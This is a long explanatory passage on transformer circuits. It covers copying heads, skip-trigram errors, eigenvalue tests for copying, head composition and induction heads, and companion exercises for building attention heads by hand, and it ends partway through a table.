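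Copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve predictions. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested tiny models on texts that give two names and then repeat one, after which the model has to predict the other. With no layers, the model gives each of the six names in its vocabulary a probability of 16.7%. Adding one layer with a single head raises the correct name's probability to about 50%. The head attends about equally to the two names, and its OV circuit raises the logit of each name it attends to. This separates the names in the text from the rest of the vocabulary's names, but doesn't identify which one was repeated.

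A copying head in a one-layer model also ignores the word before the one it copies. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives the example of a sentence that mentions a panting dog and ends "it was a hot". Since "hot dog" is a common phrase, a head may attend from " hot" to " dog" and raise the probability of " dog", although " day" would make more sense.

### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

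Some mistakes follow directly from how a head stores its skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the source token, b the destination token and c the out token. Neither factor depends on both b and c.

Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.8 from " in" and 0.5 from " at". In its OV circuit, the column for "keep" has a 3 for " mind" and a 2 for " bay". Multiplying the attention weight by the OV entry gives the amount that the head adds to each logit:

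| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to " mind" | Added to " bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " in" | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| " at" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head raises the two correct phrases, but also "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". After " at" it adds more to " mind" than to " bay", because the OV entry for " mind" is larger whatever the present token is. Different numbers would not solve the problem, because stopping "in bay" requires a zero in one of two places. Setting the attention from " in" to zero would also remove "in mind", and setting the OV entry for " bay" to zero would also remove "at bay".

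The four results form a matrix of rank 1, while a table with zeros for the two wrong phrases would have rank 2. Two heads could produce that table if one attended from " in" and raised " mind" while the other attended from " at" and raised " bay", but two heads are a lot to use on one verb. The direct path also limits the effect of the error, because it depends on the current and next tokens and should already make " bay" improbable after " in". Adding 1.6 to the logit of " bay" makes it about five times as probable relative to tokens that the head doesn't affect, which matters little if its probability started at 1 in 10,000.

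Elhage and colleagues frequently found such bugs in the weights, but they think the arrangement probably helps the model more than it hurts. They did not measure how much the bugs add to the loss, and could only guess that they persist to some extent in larger models. They find the result interesting mainly because it explains a model's mistake from its weights.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, analyse the same restriction mathematically. They study a simplified attention layer without softmax and consider functions with the same factored form, in which token i receives the sum Σ_j f(i, j) w_j. The strength of each influence, f(i, j), depends on both tokens, but its content, w_j, depends only on the source token. They prove that a single layer can represent all such functions exactly if its vectors have at least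 as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, and that shorter vectors are not enough. An ideal table for "keep" is not a function of this kind, because the content would have to change with the present token. They propose HyperAttention as a remedy, which can score three or more tokens jointly, but they have tested it only in preliminary experiments.

### A test for copying

These tables have too many entries to inspect one by one, so Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit, M = W_U W_OV^h W_E, to judge whether the head copies. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, then v is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. It might consist of one word with and without a capital letter, or of all plural words. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so it often describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words,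 each of which raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. A copying head should have mostly positive ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper, expresses the test as a ratio:

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. It depends on the size of the eigenvalues as well as how many have each sign, so eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give 7/13, or about 0.54, although three of the four are negative.

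By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model are significantly copying, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables by hand. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* provides an independent check by showing that, in small attention-only models, the ratio correlates well with a score based on what the heads do when the model runs.

The OV circuit has 50,000 rows and columns, but finding its eigenvalues takes little computation. If A and B are matrices whose shapes allow both products, AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The OV circuit's matrix, M, is the product of W_U W_O, which is 50,000 by 64, and W_V W_E, which is 64 by 50,000. Multiplying these in the reverse order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper about false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, overlooks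 this shortcut. It says the eigenvalue test takes too much computation for wide models and estimates the result from the sum of the diagonal entries.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own logits. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

M = [[−1, −3], [2, 4]]

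where the inner brackets are rows. The eigenvalues add up to −1 + 4 = 3 and their product is (−1)·4 − (−3)·2 = 2, so they are 1 and 2. The ratio is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Yet the first column is (−1, 2), which means that attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.

This happens because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction. The first token is (1, 0) = (3, −2) − 2·(1, −1), a small difference between two larger vectors. M leaves (3, −2) unchanged and doubles (1, −1), so the result is (3, −2) − 4·(1, −1) = (−1, 2). The subtracted vector has doubled and is now the larger of the two. On average the matrix still copies, since its diagonal entries, −1 and 4, have a positive mean.

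*Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) wrongly concludes from the positive eigenvalues that the OV matrix is symmetric and positive definite. The matrix above is not symmetric, and a positive definite matrix has only positive diagonal entries, so no token could lower its own logit.

One can also look at the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the diagonal to study a head that does the reverse of copying. If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries should consistently be the most negative in their columns. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78% of the time. So the diagonal of an OV circuit can predict behaviour outside toy models too, at least for this head.

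Part of the difficulty is that "copying" has no single definition. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often find heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads seem to copy something, though not individual tokens. The paper still uses the eigenvalue test as a working measure.

### Is a one-layer model fully understood?

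With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. A 12-head model has 12 of these matrices, 12 expanded QK matrices and one table for the direct path, all the same size, for a total of 62.5 billion entries. These are computed from only about 79 million weights, so the tables must contain a lot of regularity. Elhage and colleagues hoped to reveal it by decomposing the matrices, but had not settled on a method.

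"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the one-layer model "a compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. In this comparison, path expansion turns the model into the room's rules, written out on an enormous number of cards.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that whether we fully understand one-layer models depends on what "fully understand" means. It compares this understanding to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights, or to knowing what it means to query a large database. Every parameter now has a meaning in terms of tokens, and in the paper's view no algorithmic mystery is left. But it says that without a good summary, there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

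## December 2021: two layers, composition and the induction head

A second layer of attention heads is useful because of composition, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output. Without composition, an attention-only model with two layers of 12 heads would be equivalent to a one-layer model with 24, and the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use composition mainly to build induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

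### Three kinds of composition

By the time a second-layer head reads the residual stream, the stream also contains what the first layer wrote. The head reads it through W_Q, W_K and W_V, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways:

- In Q-composition, W_Q reads the earlier head's output, which changes the query.
- In K-composition, W_K reads the earlier head's output, which changes the key.
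- In V-composition, W_V reads the earlier head's output, which changes the information that the later head moves.

Take "The dog chased its" again, and suppose a first-layer head has copied information about " dog" into the stream at " chased". With K-composition, a second-layer head at " its" can attend to " chased" because that word follows " dog". With V-composition, the head may attend to " chased" for some other reason, but it copies the information about " dog" to " its", where it can raise the logit of " tail". Q-composition requires a first-layer head to have written to the stream at " its". If that head copied information about " chased" there, the second-layer head can use it in its query to attend to something that chases.

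Q- and K-composition both change the later head's attention pattern. V-composition doesn't affect the pattern, and the two heads' successive moves of information combine into one longer move, so the heads can be treated as a single unit. Heads linked by Q- or K-composition can't be combined this way, because the earlier head's output has to pass through the later head's softmax.

### The paths from tokens to logits

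For a two-layer model, the product that gives the logits has one more factor than before. With H₁ and H₂ for the sets of heads in the two layers, it is

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_{h∈H₂} A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id + Σ_{h∈H₁} A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out the brackets gives three kinds of term:

| Path | Form of the term | Number with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
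| Through one head | A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) | 24 |
| Through two heads | (A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E) | 144 |

For two layers of 12 heads, Dong and colleagues' expansion has 169 paths (13 × 13), because a path can go through any one of the heads in each layer or bypass them all. The paths that go through no heads or only one have the same form as in the one-layer model. The rest go through a head in each layer. This is V-composition, and Elhage and colleagues call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head. It has its own attention pattern, A^h₂ A^h₁, and its own OV matrix, W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁.

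The attention pattern of a virtual head adds up all the two-step routes between a pair of positions:

(A^h₂ A^h₁)_ik = Σ_j A^h₂_ij A^h₁_jk

If each head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9, the virtual head gives the token two positions back a weight of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suspect virtual heads already attend there. Similarly, a head that finds the subject of a clause and one that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

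Virtual heads might also suit small tasks. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and can move 64 numbers per token, which is far more than a model needs to pass along the fact that a story is in the past tense. There are many more virtual heads than ordinary ones, so a model could in theory use them for such details.

Their number also makes the full expansion impractical. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 virtual heads made of two heads and 380,160 made of three. It has (1 + 12)¹² paths in total, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Roughly three quarters of them pass through 11 or 12 heads, and every path has its own table of 50,000 by 50,000 entries. Path expansion can still describe chosen paths in a model of that depth, but nobody could read them all.

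### Expanding the attention scores

The logit expansion treats each attention pattern as given, so it leaves out Q- and K-composition, which determine the patterns in the second layer. To find these two kinds of composition, we also have to expand the attention scores.

After the first layer, the stream at position i is

x¹_i = W_E t_i + Σ_{h∈H₁} Σ_m A^h_im W_OV^h W_E t_m

The first part is the present token, and the other 12 are the outputs of the first-layer heads. A second-layer head scores position j from position i by computing (x¹_i)ᵀ W_QK x¹_j. Both vectors have 13 parts, so the score splits into 13 × 13 terms:

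| Query built from | Key built from | Number of terms | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | The token itself | 1 | None |
| A first-layer head's output | The token itself | 12 | Q |
| The token itself | A first-layer head's output | 12 | K |
| A first-layer head's output | A first-layer head's output | 144 | Q and K |

This again gives 169 terms, but they contribute to the scores of one second-layer head, whereas the earlier 169 were paths to the logits. The 12 second-layer heads together have 2,028 such terms.

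Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The matrix A_q describes how a first-layer head has moved information on the query side, A_k does the same for the key side, and W compares the results. The term adds

Σ_m Σ_n (A_q)_im (A_k)_jn t_mᵀ W t_n

to the score that position i gives position j. If A_q is the identity matrix, the query side uses only the token at i, and if A_k is the identity matrix, the key side uses only the token at j. With the identity on both sides, the term reduces to t_iᵀ W t_j, which is the one-layer QK circuit.

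The triple product is the hardest piece of notation in the paper because it stands for an array with six dimensions. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, shows how to draw such products. Each array is a shape with one line for every index, and joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The drawing makes it easy to see which matrices are connected and which indices remain.

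Researchers still try to explain attention patterns through pairs of this kind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains them through interactions between features instead of between tokens.

### How an induction head completes "Dursley"

Suppose a text begins "Dursley met Dursley", and the tokenizer splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley". A start token comes first, as in the paper's models. The model has read as far as the second "urs" and has to predict "ley". It can do this with two heads:

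1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the stream. The stream at the first "ley" now also contains "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head's W_K reads the copied part of the stream. The key at "ley" therefore represents "urs", the token before it.
3. At the second "urs", the induction head's W_Q reads the present token. The query represents "urs" and matches the key at "ley".
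4. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The trick is in the second step. The keys have moved one token forward relative to the text, so a search for "urs" finds the token after it. With invented scores of 8 for a match, 4 for the start token and 0 for everything else, the induction head's attention from the second "urs" is:

| Token | Predecessor copied into the stream | Score | Attention |
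|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | (itself) | 4 | 0.018 |
| " D" | Start token | 0 | under 0.001 |
| "urs" | " D" | 0 | under 0.001 |
| "ley" | "urs" | 8 | 0.980 |
| " met" | "ley" | 0 | under 0.001 |
| " D" | " met" | 0 | under 0.001 |
| "urs" | " D" | 0 | under 0.001 |

If the OV circuit's entry from "ley" to "ley" is 4, the head adds 0.980 × 4 = 3.92 to the logit of "ley". That makes "ley" about 50 times as probable relative to tokens the head doesn't affect. One step earlier, at the second " D", the same head would attend to the first "urs" and raise the logit of "urs".

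The token " met" has no earlier copy, so the start token has the highest score, 4, and receives 93% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues describe the start token as a resting place for a head that finds no match. Its value vector is small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

The term of the attention scores responsible for all this is Id ⊗ A^h₋₁ ⊗ W, where h₋₁ is the previous-token head. The identity matrix on the query side means that the query uses the present token, while A^h₋₁ on the key side means that the key uses the token before the attended one. If h₋₁ always gives the previous token a weight of 1, the term's contribution is

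t_iᵀ W t_{j−1}, with W = W_Eᵀ W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₋₁ W_E

W would have to be 8 times the identity matrix to give every match a score of 8 and every other pair a score of 0. A trained model can only approximate this, because the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and W has rank at most 64.

Without the shift, matching and copying would give the wrong answer. The term Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W compares the current token directly with the attended one, so the head would attend from the second "urs" to the first "urs", and the OV circuit would predict "urs" again.

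A one-layer model cannot build the shifted keys because its key at "ley" depends only on that token and its position, not on the token before it. The two heads also can't share a layer, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites Sanford and colleagues for a proof that a single layer cannot implement induction heads, and explores whether a slight change to attention could remove this limit.

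Copying heads in one-layer models rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow one another, whereas an induction head predicts from what followed the current token earlier in the text. In the "hot dog" example above, it would search for a previous " hot" and add almost nothing if there were none. Because it relies on an actual earlier occurrence, it can predict with more confidence and can continue names and phrases that never appeared in training.

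The two-head version is the minimum. Elhage and colleagues report that other two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back, presumably to create a term A^h₋₁ ⊗ A^h₋₂ ⊗ W. The term compares the token before the current one with the token two before the attended one. If the text also contained "nursery", split into "n", "urs" and "ery", the minimal head at the last "urs" would divide its attention between "ley" and "ery". With the extra term, the " D" before the current "urs" would match the " D" two tokens before "ley", and the head would attend more to "ley".

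Models whose residual stream contains position vectors can also use a different algorithm, which relies on Q-composition. A first-layer head at the second "urs" can attend to the first "urs" and copy its position. A second-layer head can then use that position in its query to attend to the token one position later. The paper's own models can't do this in the same way, because their values carry no position vectors to copy.

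### Finding induction heads in a trained model

Elhage and colleagues first measured how strongly the heads of one trained two-layer model compose, and then asked what the connections were for. For K-composition between a first-layer head h₁ and a second-layer head h₂, they define the measure as

‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK^h₂ takes its place, and for V-composition W_OV^h₂ does. The measure is zero if h₂ reads none of the directions that h₁ writes to. Random matrices overlap somewhat by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape.

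Most pairs of heads had composition scores well below those of random matrices, which suggests that they largely don't compose with each other. The clear exception was K-composition between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads, although a software bug left some other composition out of the diagram. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats the heads not involved in composition as, roughly, a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

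To see what the connected heads do, the researchers ran the model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the attended token. This value-weighted pattern shows how large a vector the head moves from each position, so attention to a default position such as the start token nearly disappears. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier instances of the next token, as in the pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters". The researchers also computed how much one of these heads added to the logit of the actual next token.

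Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a single famous paragraph is weak evidence. They ran a harder test on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, with the whole sequence repeated three times. Learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow others are useless on such text. If the sequence has length L, an induction head at position p in the second copy should attend to position p − L + 1, just after the earlier copy of the present token, which produces a line parallel to the diagonal in the attention pattern. The connected heads behaved as predicted, even though the text was quite unlike anything in the training data.

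The two tests rule out different explanations. A head that always attended a fixed distance back could produce the same line on the random sequence, but it could not follow names that recur at irregular distances in the Harry Potter paragraph. A head that had learned common names could do well on the paragraph but not on random tokens.

Attention patterns still don't reveal the mechanism. If the heads use the proposed algorithm, the OV circuit must copy, and the matrix W in the K-composition term must match equal tokens. A matching matrix gives high scores to pairs of equal tokens, so the researchers could apply the eigenvalue test for copying to both matrices. They plotted each head as a point, with the eigenvalue ratio for one matrix on each axis. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both ratios are high.

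Elhage and colleagues raise the objection that this could be circular, because they had chosen the heads for their strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. For example, W and −W have the same Frobenius norm, but their eigenvalues have opposite signs. A head with −W would attend away from the tokens that an induction head attends to. Strong K-composition also doesn't show whether the OV circuit copies.

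That answer is fairly convincing, although positive eigenvalues are not proof here, just as they were not for copying heads. The random-token test makes this less worrying because it shows the running model matching and copying arbitrary tokens. The case for the mechanism rests on the agreement between behaviour and weights. However, all of the detailed evidence comes from one small model without MLP layers, and separate experiments were needed to study the role of induction heads in larger models.

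### Measuring the virtual heads by replaying the model

The composition measure showed little V-composition between any two heads, but 144 small effects could still add up to a large one. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted to remove all the virtual heads at once and measure how much the loss increased. An ordinary ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, doesn't work here because a virtual head is a term in an equation and has no separate output when the model runs.

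Their solution is to run the model several times on the same text and feed outputs from one run into the next:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Add the outputs saved in step 2, and save the new outputs that the heads compute. The logits now include the direct path and all paths through one head.
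4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Every repetition admits paths through one more head.

To see why this works, suppose the stream holds a single number, starting at 10. With frozen attention patterns, the first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.5, and the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.2. Each head adds its result to the stream. In the full model, the first head adds 5, and the second head reads 15 and adds 3, for a total of 18.

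| Run | What the heads read | Outputs saved | Outputs added | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 10 |
| Step 3 | 10 and 15 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 17 |
| Step 4 | 10 and 15 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 18 |

The direct path contributes 10, the two single heads contribute 5 + 2 = 7, and the virtual head contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. In a real model, the differences in loss between successive runs show how much each order of path improves the predictions. The method takes 4 runs for a two-layer model and 14 for a twelve-layer one, which is manageable even though the twelve-layer model's 2.3 × 10¹³ paths are too many to list.

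In the two-layer model, adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues conclude that anyone studying this model should concentrate on the direct path and the individual heads. When they divided the individual heads by layer, those in the second layer mattered more. They speculate that virtual heads will be more important in larger models.

Adhikari found something similar on a different task, in which tiny models have to pick the name that was not repeated. A model with two layers of one head each composes mainly through queries and keys. However, a single layer with two heads also solved the task perfectly. One head raised both names, and the other raised the correct name relative to the wrong one. This result comes from a vocabulary of six names and a fixed sentence pattern, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text.

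The attention patterns saved for the replay method already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition. An induction head therefore attends to the right token in every run, even in step 2, where no first-layer head writes to the stream. The path count lists its contribution under "one head", although two heads were needed to produce it. So the finding that second-layer heads matter most does not show that the first layer is dispensable. Elhage and colleagues point out that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

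### What an attention map leaves out

The attention map of a previous-token head is a line just below the diagonal, the same on every text. Someone who saw only this map might guess that the head helps with common word pairs or three-word phrases. They couldn't tell from it that the head also makes repeated names predictable, because that effect goes through another head's keys. They would also miss it if they looked only at the head's direct effect on the logits.

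Even people who know the mechanism can confuse the two heads' roles. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in a page of course notes titled *Induction*, describe the previous-token head as searching for an earlier occurrence of "cat" and recalling that "sat" came next. The induction head does that search, while the previous-token head always attends one position back, even in a text with no repetition.

The induction head's own map is more informative because it shows the earlier token that the model predicts will recur, which explains the prediction well for many tokens. But the map shows strong attention to "ley" and almost none to the "urs" before it, even though the head attends to "ley" because it follows "urs". If another token replaced the first "urs" in the worked example, the key at "ley" would no longer match, and attention to "ley" would fall from 0.980 to about 0.016.

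Attribution methods based on gradients can overlook that token as well. They estimate an input's importance from how much a small change in it would affect the output. A softmax weight a changes with its score at the rate a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when it is 0.980. As the induction head's attention weight on the token approaches 1, a small change in the key seems to matter less, even though replacing the token would remove the prediction. Elhage and colleagues suggest induction heads as a test case for such methods.

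The framework also gives a more precise answer to the old, disputed question of whether attention patterns explain a model's output. In an attention-only model, when a head acts alone, its attention pattern and OV circuit together show what it contributes to the logits. When heads compose, the pattern leaves out part of the explanation. With Q- or K-composition, the reason a head attends to a token may lie in tokens that receive little attention. With V-composition, the head may pass on information that came from a different token than the one it attends to.

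## The companion exercises: writing attention heads by hand

Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction algorithm from the weights of trained models. In the exercises that accompany the paper, students instead start with an algorithm and write weights that carry it out. Anthropic's researchers explain on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they used such problems themselves, to make sure they understood transformers "all the way down to individual parameters, and not blurring over any confusions". A student who fills in the matrices for a head that copies the previous token has to work out which dimensions it reads and whether the dimensions it writes to are free, questions that are easy to skip when only reading about the head.

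Most of the warm-up questions review what a single head's four matrices do (W_O appears as W_out), how to rewrite the head with W_QK and W_OV, and what rank these products have.

The last warm-up question is harder. It is about the singular values of W_V² W_O¹, the virtual weights from one head's output to a later head's values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all zero, nothing gets through. If one is 1 and the rest are zero, as in Exercise 1, exactly one number gets through at full strength.

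### Exercise 1: looking two tokens back

In Exercise 1, students build a virtual head that looks two tokens back, a kind that Elhage and colleagues suspected existed in small models. It combines a previous-token head from each layer and doesn't need a dedicated head. At least one small attention-only model does have a dedicated head for looking two tokens back, which the web article *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares with the model's previous-token head.

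The residual stream has 16 dimensions, numbered 0 to 15, and each head has 4. Suppose the token vectors use only dimensions 0 to 7, so the rest are free at the start. Head 1 has to copy dimensions 0 to 3 of the previous token to dimensions 8 to 11. Head 2 has to copy three more dimensions of the previous token, plus one dimension from the token before that. One solution is below, with dots for zeros. W_O has 16 rows and 4 columns, so it is shown transposed.

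```
            0-3       4-7       8-11      12-15
W_V¹        1 . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
            . 1 . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
            . . 1 .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
            . . . 1   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
```

(W_O¹)ᵀ     . . . .   . . . .   1 . . .   . . . .
            . . . .   . . . .   . 1 . .   . . . .
            . . . .   . . . .   . . 1 .   . . . .
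            . . . .   . . . .   . . . 1   . . . .

W_V²        . . . .   1 . . .   . . . .   . . . .
            . . . .   . 1 . .   . . . .   . . . .
            . . . .   . . 1 .   . . . .   . . . .
            . . . .   . . . .   1 . . .   . . . .

(W_O²)ᵀ     . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   1 . . .
            . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . 1 . .
            . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . 1 .
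            . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . 1
```

Many other choices are correct, as long as W_V² reads one dimension that head 1 writes to (here dimension 8) and three that head 1 neither reads nor writes.

Suppose the text is "The dog chased", and dimension 0 holds 5 for "The" and 3 for " dog". Head 1 writes the 5 into dimension 8 at " dog" and the 3 into dimension 8 at " chased". Head 2 then reads the 5 from dimension 8 at " dog" and writes it into dimension 15 at " chased". The " chased" position now holds the dimension 0 values of both earlier words.

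Next, students multiply out the matrices. Each non-zero entry of the products is a 1 that copies one dimension to another:

| Matrix | Copies |
|---|---|
| W_OV¹ = W_O¹ W_V¹ | 0→8, 1→9, 2→10, 3→11 |
| W_OV² = W_O² W_V² | 4→12, 5→13, 6→14, 8→15 |
| W_OV² W_OV¹ | 0→15 |

Both heads have the same attention pattern, P, which attends to the previous token. Path expansion therefore gives

x² = x⁰ + (P ⊗ (W_OV¹ + W_OV²)) x⁰ + (P² ⊗ W_OV² W_OV¹) x⁰

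and P² attends two tokens back. The sum W_OV¹ + W_OV² has eight entries, but 8→15 copies nothing along this path, because dimension 8 is empty in x⁰. So the previous token supplies seven numbers and the token before it supplies one. That is the split in the official solution, in which the two heads devote 7/8 of their capacity to one task and 1/8 to the other. The fraction counts the numbers that arrive. Head 1's copy of dimension 0 is useful in itself and also forms the first half of the two-step route, so the virtual head takes up only one of head 2's four dimensions.

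### Exercise 2: an induction head that copies a position

Exercise 2 covers the other way of building induction heads, which uses Q-composition and copies an earlier token's position instead of its identity. It is called pointer arithmetic because in programming a pointer is a variable that records where another variable is stored.

The position vectors in the exercise are sine and cosine waves of several frequencies, but one frequency is enough for a short text. If we number the positions in the earlier example, "Dursley met Dursley", from 0 and turn the position code by 30 degrees at each step, position p has the code (cos 30°p, sin 30°p). The dot product of the codes for positions i and j is cos(30°(i − j)), which is 1 when the positions are equal and, in a text this short, falls as they move apart.

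Students build the heads in six steps:

**(a) Match content.** W_Q and W_K both project onto the first four principal components of the token embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so a token scores highly with tokens similar to itself. According to the official solution, applying the same rotation to both matrices would not change the head, because the dot products would stay the same.

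**(b) Match position.** If W_Q and W_K both read the position code instead, each token attends most to itself.

**(c) Select the previous position.** W_K reads the code as before, but W_Q also rotates it back one step, using the matrix R₋ with rows (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866). For example, R₋ turns the code of position 6, (−1, 0), into (−0.866, 0.5), the code of position 5.

**(d) Find an earlier copy of the present token.** Matching content is not enough, because the best match for a token is often the token itself. Nanda calls this problem "surprisingly hard" to get around, since a token's identity and its position lie along separate directions in the stream. The solution is to use eight-dimensional queries and keys, four for content as in (a) and four for position as in (b), and to multiply the position part of the query by −β. If equal tokens score 10 for content, different tokens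 score 0 and β is 4, the score is

10 · [same token] − 4 cos 30°(i − j)

**(e) Copy the position.** W_V reads the position code of the attended token, and W_O writes it to two free directions, v₀ and v₁. (The official version copies eight dimensions of the position embedding.)

**(f) Attend to the next position.** The second head's W_Q reads the position code from v₀ and v₁ and rotates it forward by one step, using the matrix R₊ with rows (0.866, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.866). W_K reads the position code without rotating it. We also multiply W_Q by 50 to make attention sharp.

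The table shows the scores that the second "urs" gives each token:

| Position | Token | Position code | Score, first head | Score, second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start token | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | " D" | (0.866, 0.5) | 3.46 | 25 |
| 2 | "urs" | (0.5, 0.866) | 12 | 43.3 |
| 3 | "ley" | (0, 1) | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | " met" | (−0.5, 0.866) | −2 | 43.3 |
| 5 | " D" | (−0.866, 0.5) | −3.46 | 25 |
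| 6 | "urs" | (−1, 0) | 6 | 0 |

The first head gives 99.7% of its attention to position 2 and copies almost exactly (0.5, 0.866). R₊ turns this into (0, 1), the code of position 3. The second head then gives "ley" 99.8% of its attention. If its OV circuit copies, the head raises the logit of "ley", as the induction head in the trained model did. The exercise ends once the head attends to the right token, so students don't have to write that circuit.

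The example also shows why β is needed. With β = 0, the first head would divide its attention equally between the two copies of "urs", at positions 2 and 6. The average of their codes is (−0.25, 0.433), which points toward position 4. Adding one gives position 5, so the second head would attend to " D". Two earlier copies of a token cause the same problem, because a single frequency can represent only the point halfway between them. Higher frequencies can distinguish the two positions.

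Exercise 2 assumes sinusoidal position codes, and GPT-2 seems to learn something similar. The position vectors it learns during training form a helix, according to *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post suggested that this shape lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens using the same rotation anywhere in the text.

### Why some models can't use this method

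The models that Elhage and colleagues studied cannot carry out step (e), because W_V never receives the position code. At the second "urs", the first head could still attend to position 2, but it would copy nothing to v₀ and v₁. The second head's query would then be zero, so it would attend equally to all seven tokens.

Rotary models such as DeepSeek-V3 have the same limitation, because they mark word order by rotating the queries and keys but not the values.

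Nanda mentions that a model might still work out absolute positions because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head that attends equally to everything it can see gives the start token a weight of 1/3 at position 2 and 1/7 at position 6. If the head copies something that only the start token has, the amount it copies indicates the position. Later heads could then move this information between tokens. Nanda had explored this in a toy model but did not yet know whether real rotary models build induction heads this way.

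### Exercise 3: copying the previous token instead

In Exercise 3, students build an induction head that doesn't need to move positions. It is the K-composition version from the paper, with a previous-token head in the first layer. The problem set has worked answers for the first two exercises but not for this one.

A stream of ten dimensions is enough for our text. Dimensions 0–3 hold the token's identity, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for " D", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "urs", (0, 0, 1, 0) for "ley" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for " met". The start token has zeros there. Dimensions 4–7 are free, and head 1 will copy the previous token's identity into them. Dimensions 8 and 9 receive the position code, but only when a head computes queries and keys, as in the paper's models. Each matrix is made of blocks:

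| Matrix | Identity (0–3) | Copied identity (4–7) | Position (8–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q¹ | 0 | 0 | 50 R₋ |
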